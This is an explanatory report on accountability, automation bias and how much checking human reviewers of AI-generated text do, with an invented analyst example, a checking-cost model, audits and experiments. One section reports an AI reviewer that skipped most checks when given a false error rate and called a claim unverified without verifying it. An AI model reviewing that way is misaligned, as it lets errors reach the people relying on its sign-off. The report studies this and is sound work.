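# Accountability and Quality Control in Human Review of AI-Generated Content

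## What human review of AI output is, and what it means to answer for it

Human review of AI-generated content means having a person check text, code or a report that an AI model has produced before other people rely on it. Organisations that publish, file or ship such material usually say that a person looks at it first, such as an editor, a lawyer checking a court filing, or a programmer reading a proposed change to a program. The reviewer tries to catch the model's errors, which range from a misplaced digit to a court case that does not exist. How well the check works depends on what the reviewer knows and how much time there is. Many people assume it also depends on what happens to the reviewer when an error gets through.

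The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can step in if necessary. The EDPS had in mind systems that decide things about people, such as who gets a benefit or a loan. The definition also applies to AI-generated text, even though text decides nothing by itself, because someone has to read and judge the text and have the power to stop it from being released.

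### The path of one brief

In an invented case, a small research firm sells one-page briefs on listed companies to pension funds, and a client has ordered one on a ferry operator called Calder. The firm gives a language model Calder's latest annual filing and asks for a page. The model drafts three versions. Colin, the head of research, picks the one that reads best and passes it to Ruth, an analyst, for checking. Ruth can accept the draft, correct it or reject it. When she is satisfied, she enters her initials in the firm's release log. That entry is the sign-off, a named person's recorded approval of a piece of work for release. The firm then emails the brief to the client with Colin's name at the bottom.

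The draft gives Calder's revenue as £412 million, which is last year's figure. The filing shows both years in separate columns, and this year's figure is £371 million. If Ruth spots the mistake, she changes one number and the client never hears of it. If she misses it, the brief contains an escaped error, one that passes review and reaches the people who use the output.

Ruth may or may not be penalised for the error. The client may never compare the brief with the filing. If the client does complain, the firm may look up the log and find her initials, or it may just apologise and send a corrected page. Suppose clients find and report one escaped error in five, and the firm traces one complaint in four to the analyst who signed. The chance that a given error is traced to Ruth is then 1/5 × 1/4, or one in twenty. If the penalty in lost bonus and embarrassment is equivalent to £2,000, her personal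 stake in the error is one-twentieth of that, or £100. A pension fund that bought shares relying on the wrong revenue figure could lose far more.

People can supervise an automated system at several stages, including before deployment. The EDPS regards supervision during operation as potentially the most consequential, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. For the Calder brief, that period runs from when Ruth receives the draft until the email is sent. The firm can send a correction afterwards, but by then the client may have acted.

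Ruth's initials don't show that she checked anything, because they look the same in the log whether she spent forty minutes with the filing or four seconds with the draft. Rubber-stamping is signing off without a check that could have found an error. The EDPS makes the same distinction when it separates meaningful oversight, which improves the quality of decisions, from oversight as a procedural formality. It adds that when a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated, which would make a rubber-stamped brief an unreviewed one.

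What the firm has asked Ruth to do therefore matters a good deal. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) advised organisations to define oversight clearly and document it, and to use more formal procedures where the risk to people is higher. An instruction such as "Compare every figure with the filing and write down the page number" defines the review far better than "Please review", and following it leaves a record that someone else can check.

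### Reviewer, curator, author, organisation

Ruth is the reviewer. She checks the output before use and can accept, correct or reject it. Colin is the curator. He chooses which output the firm releases and puts his name or position behind the choice. This is different work from Ruth's, because he can pick the clearest of three drafts without looking up a single number. The drafts may also limit his choice without his noticing, since, as the EDPS points out, a system's outputs can frame the options a person considers. If all three drafts leave out the same awkward fact about Calder, the one he picks will leave it out too.

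Often the person who checks AI output also answers for it. The editor of a small newsletter may pick the AI draft, check it and publish it under her own name. In software, a project's maintainer may review a pull request (a proposed change to the code) and also decide whether to merge it. But these can be different people, so it helps to ask who looked for errors and whose name is on the result.

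The author of a machine draft is hard to identify. When Ruth wrote briefs herself, she typed £371 million because she had just read it in the filing, so she knew the source when she wrote the sentence. When a machine writes the draft, nobody in the firm knows the source at first. Ruth has to look for it, and the sentence reads just as smoothly if there isn't one. A firm may still name her as the author, which gives the client someone to blame but doesn't give her the knowledge she would have gained by doing the research.

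The organisation behind all of them signs the contract, takes the fee and decides how many briefs Ruth must clear in a day. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich democracies, covers both organisations and individuals in its AI principles. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* states that both should answer for the proper functioning of AI systems, according to their role and the context. They should also ensure traceability, including by tracking decisions made along the way. Without a release log, the firm could still apologise for the Calder error and refund the fee, but it could not say who had let the error through, and Ruth's stake would fall to almost nothing.

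### What accountability consists of

In a 1999 review of the research, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock defined accountability as the expectation, spoken or unspoken, that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others. People who are accountable in this sense also expect consequences if their justification is poor. Because accountability depends on expectation, a penalty that comes as a complete surprise cannot have made a reviewer check harder beforehand, but a threat the firm would never carry out may work for years if the reviewer believes it.

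In *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education*, Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2016) applied the 1999 review to American schools and described its four mechanisms that make people feel accountable. The most basic is the presence of another person. Ruth has this if a colleague at the next desk can see whether the filing is open on her screen. Identifiability means that she expects others to attribute the result to her, as they can from her initials in the log. Reason giving means that she expects to explain herself, perhaps at a weekly meeting where each analyst talks through one brief. Evaluation means that she expects somebody to assess her work, with consequences that depend on the assessment.

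These come apart easily. Initials that nobody ever reads make Ruth identifiable on paper and bring no evaluation at all. If the firm counts errors by department and not by analyst, it evaluates the department and leaves her out of it. Gill and colleagues found a comparable imbalance in high-stakes school testing, which relied on identifiability and evaluation and made little use of the other two mechanisms. They also concluded that transparency can create accountability without any explicit reward or sanction. If that holds for reviewers, a meeting where Ruth has to show her working might do some of what a fine would do, and a calculation that counts only the formal penalty would understate her stake. (The £2,000 above includes something for embarrassment, though any such number is a guess.)

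Responsibility and liability are easily confused with accountability. Responsibility, in the sense that matters for review, is the duty itself. The firm gave Ruth the Calder brief to check, so checking it is her job. Liability means facing legal consequences. The OECD makes similar distinctions, associating liability with adverse legal consequences and accountability with an expectation that guides conduct and lets people explain their decisions, though it notes that responsibility can also mean simply that someone caused an outcome. Ruth can have the duty without being accountable, if no one will ever ask how she carried it out. The firm can be liable while she is not accountable, if the client sues, the insurer pays, and nobody opens the log. Or she may have to answer to Colin for an error that has no legal consequences for anyone. Statutes and professional rules sometimes determine who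 has the duty and who is liable, but they need not assign both to the reviewer.

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence agencies, Tetlock and Mellers warned that accountability is "no panacea". Gill and colleagues likewise held that its effects can be good or bad, depending on the type of accountability, the setting and the task. A reviewer who fears blame might check more carefully, but she might also reject sound drafts to be safe, or spend time on a paper trail that protects her and does little for the client.

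### Judging the check or judging the result

Colin could hold Ruth to account for how she did the check (process accountability) or only for whether the published figures were right (outcome accountability). Under the first, he would ask whether she opened the filing, which figures she compared and what she did about the ones she could not find. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes the pure form of each as giving minimal regard to the other, and adds that most real systems are hybrids that lean towards one. The legal standard of due care is an example of process accountability. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) explain that a business decision is bad in the legal sense if it violates due care, and that a decision that merely loses money need not be bad.

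The two standards can lead to opposite judgments of the same piece of work. If Ruth traces every figure to its page and Calder restates its accounts three months later, the brief was wrong even though she did all that anyone could ask. If she instead skims the draft and signs it, her work is perfect when judged by the outcome, as long as the draft happens to be correct.

Patil and colleagues report that defenders of process accountability think it prudent to reward good practices that employees can control. These defenders consider it unfair and inefficient to hold people accountable for results they cannot control, since that rewards the lucky. Those who favour outcome accountability reply that pressure for results pushes people to find new ways to control what had seemed uncontrollable. They add that process accountability can become mere ritual, with employees excusing a poor result by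 pointing to the approved steps they took.

Both complaints are stronger when the work under review is AI output. An outcome standard can't easily distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones when most drafts are good. If the model makes a serious mistake in one brief out of fifty, an analyst who checks nothing will still have forty-nine clean briefs, and her record will look much like a careful colleague's until the flawed one. But a process standard that only requires ticking a box marked "verified" can be met without checking anything. The log of page numbers is better than the box because Colin can take three entries at random and look them up. Even so, Patil and colleagues caution that where an organisation already has firm norms about correct procedure, process accountability may teach people to conform to them even when the procedure is poor. If the firm's procedure covers only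 the figures in the draft, Ruth can follow it exactly and still miss whatever the draft leaves out.

### Automation bias and the two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking it oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, described users who grow less vigilant about both the system and the task, and who give the system more responsibility than its designers intended. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, emphasized people's preference for the automated recommendation even when contradictory and more accurate information is available. Ruth can rely on a good tool without being biased, and she doesn't need to redo Calder's accounts from the receipts. Her reliance becomes a bias when she lets the draft replace a check that she could have made and that it was her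 job to make.

The bias leads to two kinds of error, which Linda Skitka defined for pilots and other operators of automated equipment in *Automation*, a report for NASA. An error of commission happens when someone follows an automated directive without verifying it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. Ruth commits one if she passes the £412 million figure with the filing open in the next window. A programmer commits one by approving an AI-written pull request that calculates refunds on the price before discount when the specification says after discount. The definition covers both a programmer who never opened the specification and one who read it but trusted the code more.

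An error of omission happens when someone fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. Suppose a note on page 84 of the filing discloses that Calder may be unable to repay a loan due in the spring, and the draft does not mention it. Ruth checks every number in the draft, finds them all correct and signs, but the client still has a misleading brief. In code, an AI review tool might flag two badly named variables in a pull request but miss that the change lets any customer download any other customer's invoices. The human reviewer fixes the names and merges the change without noticing the flaw either. Omissions can be harder for a later reader to catch than commission errors, because they may leave nothing false on the page.

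Researchers also speak of automation complacency, and they disagree about how far it differs from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) linked complacency to conditions in which several tasks compete for the operator's attention, and sought to explain both with one theory. Romeo and Conti treat the terms as interchangeable for simplicity. A narrower usage has emerged for AI-generated text. Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, define AI complacency as an employee's tendency to intentionally neglect validating AI output, even when it contains factual errors. They argue that fluent output creates an illusion of reliability, and they attribute the neglect to a lack of accountability for monitoring the output, which they distinguish from accountability for performance.

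The word "intentionally" makes a large difference. If Ruth left the filing closed because opening it was tedious and nobody would ever know, her lapse was a choice, and different consequences might have changed it. If she opened the filing and read last year's column when she meant to read this year's, it is much less clear how a bigger penalty would have helped. The client receives the same missed error either way, and Colin cannot tell from the release log which one happened.

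### Two questions

Bylines, signatures on court filings and many company policies are based on the assumption that a personal stake makes reviewers more careful. Researchers have tested this by comparing people who are held accountable for their checking with people who are not. More careful review does not necessarily lead to fewer errors, though, and it takes time that someone has to pay for.

If the research firm dropped the log, took Colin's name off the page and sent out four hundred briefs a day, nobody would have a stake in checking them carefully. Some errors might still come to light because a client complained, a second model compared the figures with the filings, or a competitor pointed them out. Defining terms cannot settle whether these substitutes would catch what a careful Ruth would have caught, or who would bear the harm from errors in the meantime.

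## How much checking is worth a reviewer's time

Every minute Ruth spends on the Calder filing costs the firm money, and she finds less in the later minutes than in the early ones. At some point she ought to stop, even if she and Colin agree about how bad an error would be. Lijo (2026) calculated that point in *Counting the Bandages*, as part of an argument about how to measure the time that AI saves. The underlying mathematics comes from search theory, the study of how to spread limited effort when looking for something. Koopman (1957) published the main result after an earlier version had appeared in a confidential report for the US Navy.

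### The checking model

Lijo supposes that a draft contains an error with probability q, and never more than one error that matters. The reviewer decides in advance to check for V minutes. If there is an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average (κ is the Greek letter kappa), and the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ = 5, a reviewer catches 18% of the errors in the first minute and 18% of the remaining errors in each later minute. The total is 63% after five minutes and 86% after ten.

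An error that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs c minutes later on, and often somebody else has to spend them. The expected cost of a draft is therefore the checking time, plus the repairs, plus the damage from whatever gets through:

V + q(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + q e^(−V/κ) c

To find the best V, suppose the reviewer is thinking of adding one more minute. It would catch about 1/κ of the errors that would otherwise escape, and each catch would save c − R minutes. If a share ε of all drafts would still go out with an error, the extra minute gains ε(c − R)/κ minutes on average. It is worth adding as long as that is more than one, so the reviewer should stop when

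ε = κ/(c − R)

That is the escape rate, the share of drafts that reach the client with an error in them. Since ε also equals q e^(−V/κ), the best checking time is

V = κ ln(q(c − R)/κ)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to fix. If one draft in ten has an error, the reviewer should check for 12.3 minutes, and errors will escape in 0.85% of drafts. Lowering that rate further would take more time in checking than it would save in fixing errors.

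### Better drafts and misplaced trust

The escape rate κ/(c − R) does not depend on q, the drafting model's error rate. Suppose the research firm replaces its drafting model with one that makes an error in 1% of briefs instead of 10%. Ruth's best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 0.8, and errors still escape in 0.85% of briefs. Her clients get their briefs sooner, but the briefs are no more reliable, because she has used the whole improvement to save time. Once the drafting model errs in fewer than 0.85% of briefs, checking is no longer worth her time, so she stops, and any further improvement in the model makes the briefs her clients receive more reliable.

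As long as checking is still worth the time, a firm can let fewer errors through by making them easier to find. If the draft came with a page number beside every figure and κ fell to 2.5 minutes, Ruth would check for 7.9 minutes and let through 0.42%, making her faster and more accurate than before.

All of this assumes that she knows how often the drafting model is wrong. If she thinks it errs in 1% of briefs when the true rate is 10%, she checks each brief for only 0.8 minutes, and errors escape in 8.5% of them. She spends about 12 minutes less on each brief than she would if she knew the true rate, but once the damage from the escaped errors is counted, she loses a net 33.5 minutes per brief. Lijo's general formula for this loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m), where m is the factor by which the reviewer underestimates the error rate. It applies as long as she still does some checking. Overestimating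 the rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes per brief.

A published experiment with management consultants fits this pattern. GPT-4 handled the task badly, although it looked like ordinary consulting work. As Lijo recounts, consultants who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes on average, and 60% of them reached the right answer. Consultants without GPT-4 took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% were right. Those using GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or they may have judged its reliability accurately but had little to lose from a wrong answer. Lijo accepts that the published data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

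### When the reviewer pays only part of the cost

Lijo's reviewer weighs the full cost of an escaped error, no matter who pays it, but Ruth may not. Her expected personal loss from the Calder error was £100, based on a one-in-twenty chance of a £2,000 penalty. If an hour of her time is worth £50, that loss is equivalent to 120 minutes of her time, while the error's total cost to everyone is equivalent to 600 minutes.

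Replacing c in the formulas with the reviewer's personal stake, x, is this report's own step, not Lijo's. A close precedent is *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), which gives the worker and the institution separate losses from failure and shows that even an unbiased worker can rationally hand over too much to AI and check too little. With x in place of c, the reviewer checks for κ ln(q(x − R)/κ) minutes and errors escape at the rate κ/(x − R). In the table below, κ, R and q are as before, and the last column still counts the full 600 minutes for each escaped error.

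| Personal stake (minutes) | Checking time (minutes) | Drafts with an escaped error | Total cost per draft (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12.3 | 0.85% | about 18 |
| 120 | 3.9 | 4.5% | about 32 |
| 60 | 0 | 10% | 60 |

With a stake of 120 minutes, Ruth saves more than eight minutes of checking on each brief, but the total time lost rises by more than thirteen minutes. She isn't lazy, and her estimate of the error rate is exactly right. If her stake were 60 minutes, her best choice would be to sign without checking.

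The minimum stake that gets Ruth to check is R + κ/q, which grows as the drafting model improves. It is 60 minutes when 10% of drafts are wrong, 260 minutes at 2% and 510 minutes at 1%. Ruth's stake is 120 minutes, so she stops checking once the error rate drops below 4.5%, although checking remains worthwhile for the firm and its clients down to 0.85%. Between those two rates, better drafting makes rubber-stamping more attractive to her while the firm still needs her to check. Huang and colleagues found something similar in their model, where small changes in ability could tip a worker abruptly from verifying to not verifying, and a more capable AI system could leave the institution worse off.

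The formula also shows why Colin would find it hard to tell what caused a hasty review. A reviewer with the full 600-minute stake who believes the drafting model errs a tenth as often as it does will check for 0.8 minutes. So will a reviewer with accurate beliefs and a stake of 69 minutes, and their timings and errors will look the same. Showing them the drafting model's true record would fix the problem only for the first reviewer, because the second already knows it.

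### Raising the stake with audits

Colin can increase Ruth's stake without changing the penalty by making it more likely that an error is traced to her. One way is a blind audit, in which a colleague picks signed briefs at random and compares them with the filings without knowing how she checked them. If the colleague finds every error in the audited briefs, auditing 21% of briefs raises the chance that an error is traced to her from one in twenty to one in four. Her stake is then a quarter of £2,000, or £500, which is worth 600 minutes of her time and equals the full cost of the error.

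If she knows about the audits and responds as the formula predicts, the total time per brief falls from about 32 minutes to 18, not counting the audits. The audits save time overall if each takes less than about an hour. A real auditor will miss some errors, so Colin would need to audit a larger share.

The same audits can reveal whether review is working at all. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing whether researchers still understand work that AI has largely done for them. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Rarer failures require far more audits, and at Ruth's escape rate of 4.5%, Colin would need 99 for the same confidence. For low failure rates, the paper recommends picking cases with warning signs, such as metrics suggesting that nobody reviewed the work.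 In the research firm, Colin could start with a sign-off made four seconds after the draft arrived. The paper also recommends keeping some audits random so that trends stay visible.

Audits can also justify ending the checks, though it takes many of them. For this, the auditor has to examine drafts before anyone corrects them, to measure how often the drafting model errs. If its error rate were q, the chance of k clean drafts in a row would be (1 − q)^k. When k drafts in a row are clean and that chance is below 5%, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than q. This requires about 3/q clean drafts. For a tolerable error rate of 0.85%, Lijo's figure is 352 drafts on the same kind of task, all checked and all clean.

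The tolerable error rate has to reflect all the harm an error would cause. If Colin let Ruth set the rate based only on what she stood to lose, she would choose 4.5%, and 65 error-free drafts would be enough.

### What an AI reviewer did when told a false error rate

Lijo tested parts of the checking model on an AI reviewer, one of Anthropic's Claude models. The reviewer checked briefs that each contained nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up any line of the filings. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

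In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it made at least one lookup on all 40 drafts and no error escaped. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups on 29 of the 40, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. By the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. The whole difference came from fewer lookups, since every review that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it.

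A warning did not help much. In a further set of trials, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified but did not check anything.

These results are not direct evidence about people, because the reviewer was following instructions that stated the costs, and it had no bonus or reputation to lose. The experiment also didn't test the claim that better drafts leave the escape rate unchanged, because no errors escaped at any of the true rates of 10% or more that Lijo tried. Nine lookups covered everything, so a full check left no errors, whereas in the formula even a long check misses a few.

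The reviewer also departed from the formula, under which checking time rises gradually with the error rate. In 96% of the reviews where Lijo told it the true error rate, it looked up either none or all of the nine lines. It usually checked nothing at a stated rate of 2%, and always checked everything from 10% upwards. Partial checks were useful here, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

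All-or-nothing checking can be sensible in other cases. Suppose Ruth has a fixed list of figures to compare, the whole list takes 27 minutes, and each minute catches an equal share of the errors. Stopping partway is then never her best choice. With one draft in ten wrong, she would complete the list if her stake were above 280 minutes and otherwise not open the filing. The middle row of the table would disappear, and raising her stake from 60 to 120 minutes would not change how much she checks.

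The exact numbers depend on the assumed detection curve, a concern almost as old as the theory. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) considered the exponential curve fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks in other uses, and solved the problem for curves in general. Lijo tried two other curves and found that checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate and that the escape rate was no longer constant. But whatever the curve, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate checks for no longer than one who estimates it correctly, and lets through at least as many errors.

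### What people did when the AI was confident

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) recruited 1,501 participants online and asked each to judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Beside each statement was an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were actually true. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that increased with their accuracy.

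People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave the statement a 50% chance of being true. New participants in a second stage put in 9–11% less effort when they could see the AI's estimates. This fits the checking model, in which a lower expected error rate means less checking. People's confidence in the estimates was justified, so the reduced effort isn't evidence of over-trust.

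The lost effort did little damage. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that it made people's own judgments 2.7 percentage points less accurate on statements the AI rated very likely false, with no clear effect on the rest. A bigger problem was that people overruled the AI when they should have followed it, mostly because they trusted their own information too much. On statements where the AI was confident, they did worse than if they had copied its answer. Lijo's formulas leave out this kind of error because they assume that a reviewer never changes something that was right.

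Agarwal and colleagues therefore proposed dividing the cases. The AI would decide alone when its probability that a statement was true was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and people would judge the uncertain cases. When the AI's estimate was 50%, no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time. When the researchers tested the division in the second stage, accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 72.3% when people judged every statement with the AI's help. Hiding the AI's estimates from people on the uncertain cases made almost no difference (74.7%).

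Those cutoffs would be reckless in the research firm. They come from amateurs who spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement, and they give every mistake equal weight. A 70% chance of being right is not enough to justify emailing a revenue figure to a pension fund. Directing reviewers to the doubtful cases would transfer better, but it requires an AI system whose stated confidence is reliable for each item. The Calder draft stated last year's revenue as confidently as everything else. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people using a language model that didn't display its uncertainty did not check its wrong answers significantly more often than its right ones. With one kind of display, participants reported searching the internet for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones, which is an improvement but still left about half of the wrong answers unsearched.

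Neither experiment changed what a reviewer stood to lose. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said that a high-stakes subject prompts them to double-check an AI answer. But these are self-reports, and they concern the stakes of the subject rather than any penalty a reviewer might face. Better evidence has to come from experiments that hold only some reviewers accountable for errors.

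### A likelier penalty or a larger one

Multiplying the chance of being traced by the penalty treats the two as interchangeable. Ruth's stake reaches 600 minutes if Colin raises her chance of being traced from one in twenty to one in four, or if he leaves the chance alone and raises the penalty from £2,000 to £10,000. An employer who took the formula literally would prefer the larger penalty, because threatening it costs less than running audits.

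The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. Becker also reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the probability of punishment has more effect than changing its size. Later research supports them. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concluded from reviews of the evidence that the certainty of being caught deters people, not the severity of the punishment. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* calls the chance of being caught vastly more effective than even draconian punishment. The evidence on crime may not carry over to office work, but if reviewers resemble offenders in this respect, audits would do more for Colin than the formula suggests, and the £10,000 threat would do less.

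Penalties also run into practical ceilings. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, modelled a firm that promises to pay its client if AI-assisted work fails. To compensate the client fully on average, the payment must be at least the harm divided by the chance of proving the failure. If that chance is one in twenty, the firm has to promise twenty times the harm. It can't credibly promise more than its available capital, and courts enforce only a limited multiple of the actual loss, which Bauer puts at about four in past English cases. An employee's savings are a much lower ceiling than a firm's capital. (Penalties that courts impose on individual professionals are a separate matter, with a record of their own.)

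If Colin decides how much to audit as he goes along, a heavier penalty also leads him to audit less. It makes Ruth more careful, so he finds fewer errors and sees less reason to keep looking. As he cuts back, her chance of being traced falls, and so does her stake. Game theorists call this the "paradox of penalties". As *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) summarises it, a larger penalty lowers the rate of auditing in equilibrium, while the rate of good behaviour depends only on what the auditor stands to gain or lose. Colin can avoid this problem by fixing in advance the share of briefs he audits and keeping to it even in months when the audits find nothing.

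## Experiments that made reviewers answerable for errors

To test whether a personal stake improves checking, researchers can give two groups the same faulty automated advice, tell one group that they will have to account for their decisions, and count the errors each group lets through. Psychologists began doing this in the 1990s with cockpit automation, and some have since done it with AI-written text. Their results conflict, partly because "accountable" has meant something different in almost every experiment.

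### Students and pilots

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simple computer simulation. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and pressing a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. An automated aid announced the events that needed a response, but it missed a few and got a few wrong. The gauges were always right, so students who kept checking them could catch the aid's mistakes.

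The researchers told some of the students beforehand that they would have to justify either their overall performance or one part of it. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than students who had to justify nothing. Having to justify response speed or steering did not reduce these errors.

Accountability seems to have directed the students' effort towards whatever they expected to have to explain. If Colin only asks Ruth at the end of each week how many briefs she has cleared, he is holding her accountable but also giving her a reason to check less.

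Two other experiments support the idea that accountability can help. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found less automation bias among participants who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 undergraduates identify targets in a simulated combat task with the help of an automated aid. Students made more mistakes with an aid that was 60% reliable than with one that was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable. Accountability therefore mattered most when the aid was often wrong, so the result may not apply to an analyst who sees one bad draft in fifty.

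Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias* (1998), had professional airline pilots fly scenarios in which the automation failed to report some events and gave misleading information about others. Unlike the students, the pilots showed no significant difference in performance when made accountable. However, pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they flew and used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

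One explanation is that pilots already have a licence and passengers to think about, so an experimenter's questions add very little to their sense of accountability. If so, a new accountability rule would do most for reviewers who don't yet feel responsible for errors. But Mosier and colleagues noticed the difference between pilots only after the fact, without assigning any of them to feel more accountable, so careful pilots may just be the kind of people who feel accountable.

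### Warned of errors, or told of a duty

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared two things an employer might say to a reviewer. In the study, 93 people, nine in ten of them students, played personnel managers. An AI-based dashboard rated ten applicants for a job, and each participant picked the best five, then did the same for a second job. Each set of ratings contained three planted errors. Two applicants had good ratings although they lacked an essential requirement, and one had a poor rating because the dashboard hadn't recognised an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages behind the summary.

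Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. Another group read that data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

The warning about errors led to more checking. For the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 in the group given only the basic description. For the second job, the warned group spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of the applicants' chatbot interviews, compared with 15 seconds in the basic group. Overall, the warned group checked significantly more on four of the eighteen measures. The group with the legal duty did not differ significantly from the basic group on any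 measure, even though its members reported feeling more responsible (3.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6).

In the checking model from the previous section, a warning raises the reviewer's estimate of how often the system is wrong, and a duty with questioning afterward raises the reviewer's personal stake. The experiment had only about thirty people in each group, too few to conclude that only the estimate matters. Participants with the legal duty opened 2.2 more detailed pages than the basic group, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more. That range includes the 6.9 extra pages that the warning produced.

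Neither message improved people's choices. Every group picked between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. People who opened more of the pages that exposed the errors tended to choose better, but they may have been better at the task for other reasons.

Kupfer and colleagues also point out that people in an experiment expect to be evaluated, whatever their instructions. This affects every experiment of this kind. The "unaccountable" participants are in a laboratory or working for an online platform that records their answers, so they probably feel more accountable than an analyst who signs off a brief that nobody will check. The experiments may therefore understate the effect of accountability in workplaces without such checks.

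### Six experiments with AI-written text

Le and Kunz's experiments, with 1,370 participants in all, are the closest to Ruth's work. Each participant played an employee, read the facts of a case, and then reviewed an AI-generated text about it. The text contained planted errors that participants could find by comparing it with the facts.

| Study | AI-generated text | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
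| 1A | Four social media posts for a clothes shop | One post promised round-the-clock opening, another free shipping on every order |
| 1B | Summary of customer feedback | Praise for colour options that the reviews did not mention |
| 2 | Promotional email for a car dealership | An online-only offer became valid in the showroom too |
| 3 | Refund request | No mention of the missing charger |
| 4 | Clinic schedule | No room for the break a doctor had asked for |
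| 5 | Letter about a warranty claim | Blamed the customer's power supply, though a diagnostic report pointed to a possible defect |

In the first experiment, Le and Kunz told one group that they were responsible for verifying the AI's posts thoroughly and had to submit them to their manager and justify their decisions before anything went to the client. The other group had to do only a basic check, and the posts could go out without a manager's review. The later experiments used much the same contrast.

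These instructions gave the accountable group a stricter job description as well as someone to answer to, and the word "thoroughly" alone might explain some of the difference. Its members also knew that a manager would check their work afterward, which could tempt them to relax.

The instructions changed how accountable people felt, but much more for the car dealership's email than for the social media posts. On a seven-point scale, the two groups averaged 6.3 and 3.6 for the email, and 6.1 and 5.6 for the posts. Even the people who had to do only a basic check of the posts felt quite accountable.

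Le and Kunz then examined how felt accountability, complacency and acceptance of the text were related. In the first three studies, people who felt one point less accountable scored 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on complacency. More complacent people accepted false text more often. For the post that promised round-the-clock opening, each extra point of complacency multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.75. Complacency made no significant difference to whether people accepted the two accurate posts, so it doesn't seem to be a general tendency to accept text.

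These two links form an indirect path from felt accountability through complacency to acceptance. Along this path, each one-point drop in felt accountability was associated with 11–17% higher odds of accepting a false text, a modest effect. If half of all reviewers would accept the false email from the dealership while feeling fully accountable, lowering their felt accountability by 2.8 points, as the instructions did there, would raise the share to about 57%. For the round-the-clock post, where the instructions hardly changed how accountable people felt, the same calculation gives about 52%.

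### What the six experiments leave open

All of these estimates are based on how accountable people said they felt. An experiment is stronger than a survey because random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them is evidence that the instructions had an effect. Le and Kunz's models of acceptance instead compare people who felt more accountable with people who felt less, and those people may differ in other ways. A conscientious person might feel accountable under any instructions and also read carefully. The same problem arose with the pilots who felt accountable.

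The article doesn't report what share of each group accepted the false texts, a comparison that would settle the matter. The models include a direct path, which is any link that remains between felt accountability and acceptance after accounting for complacency. This path was not significant for any of the false texts in Studies 1A, 1B and 2.

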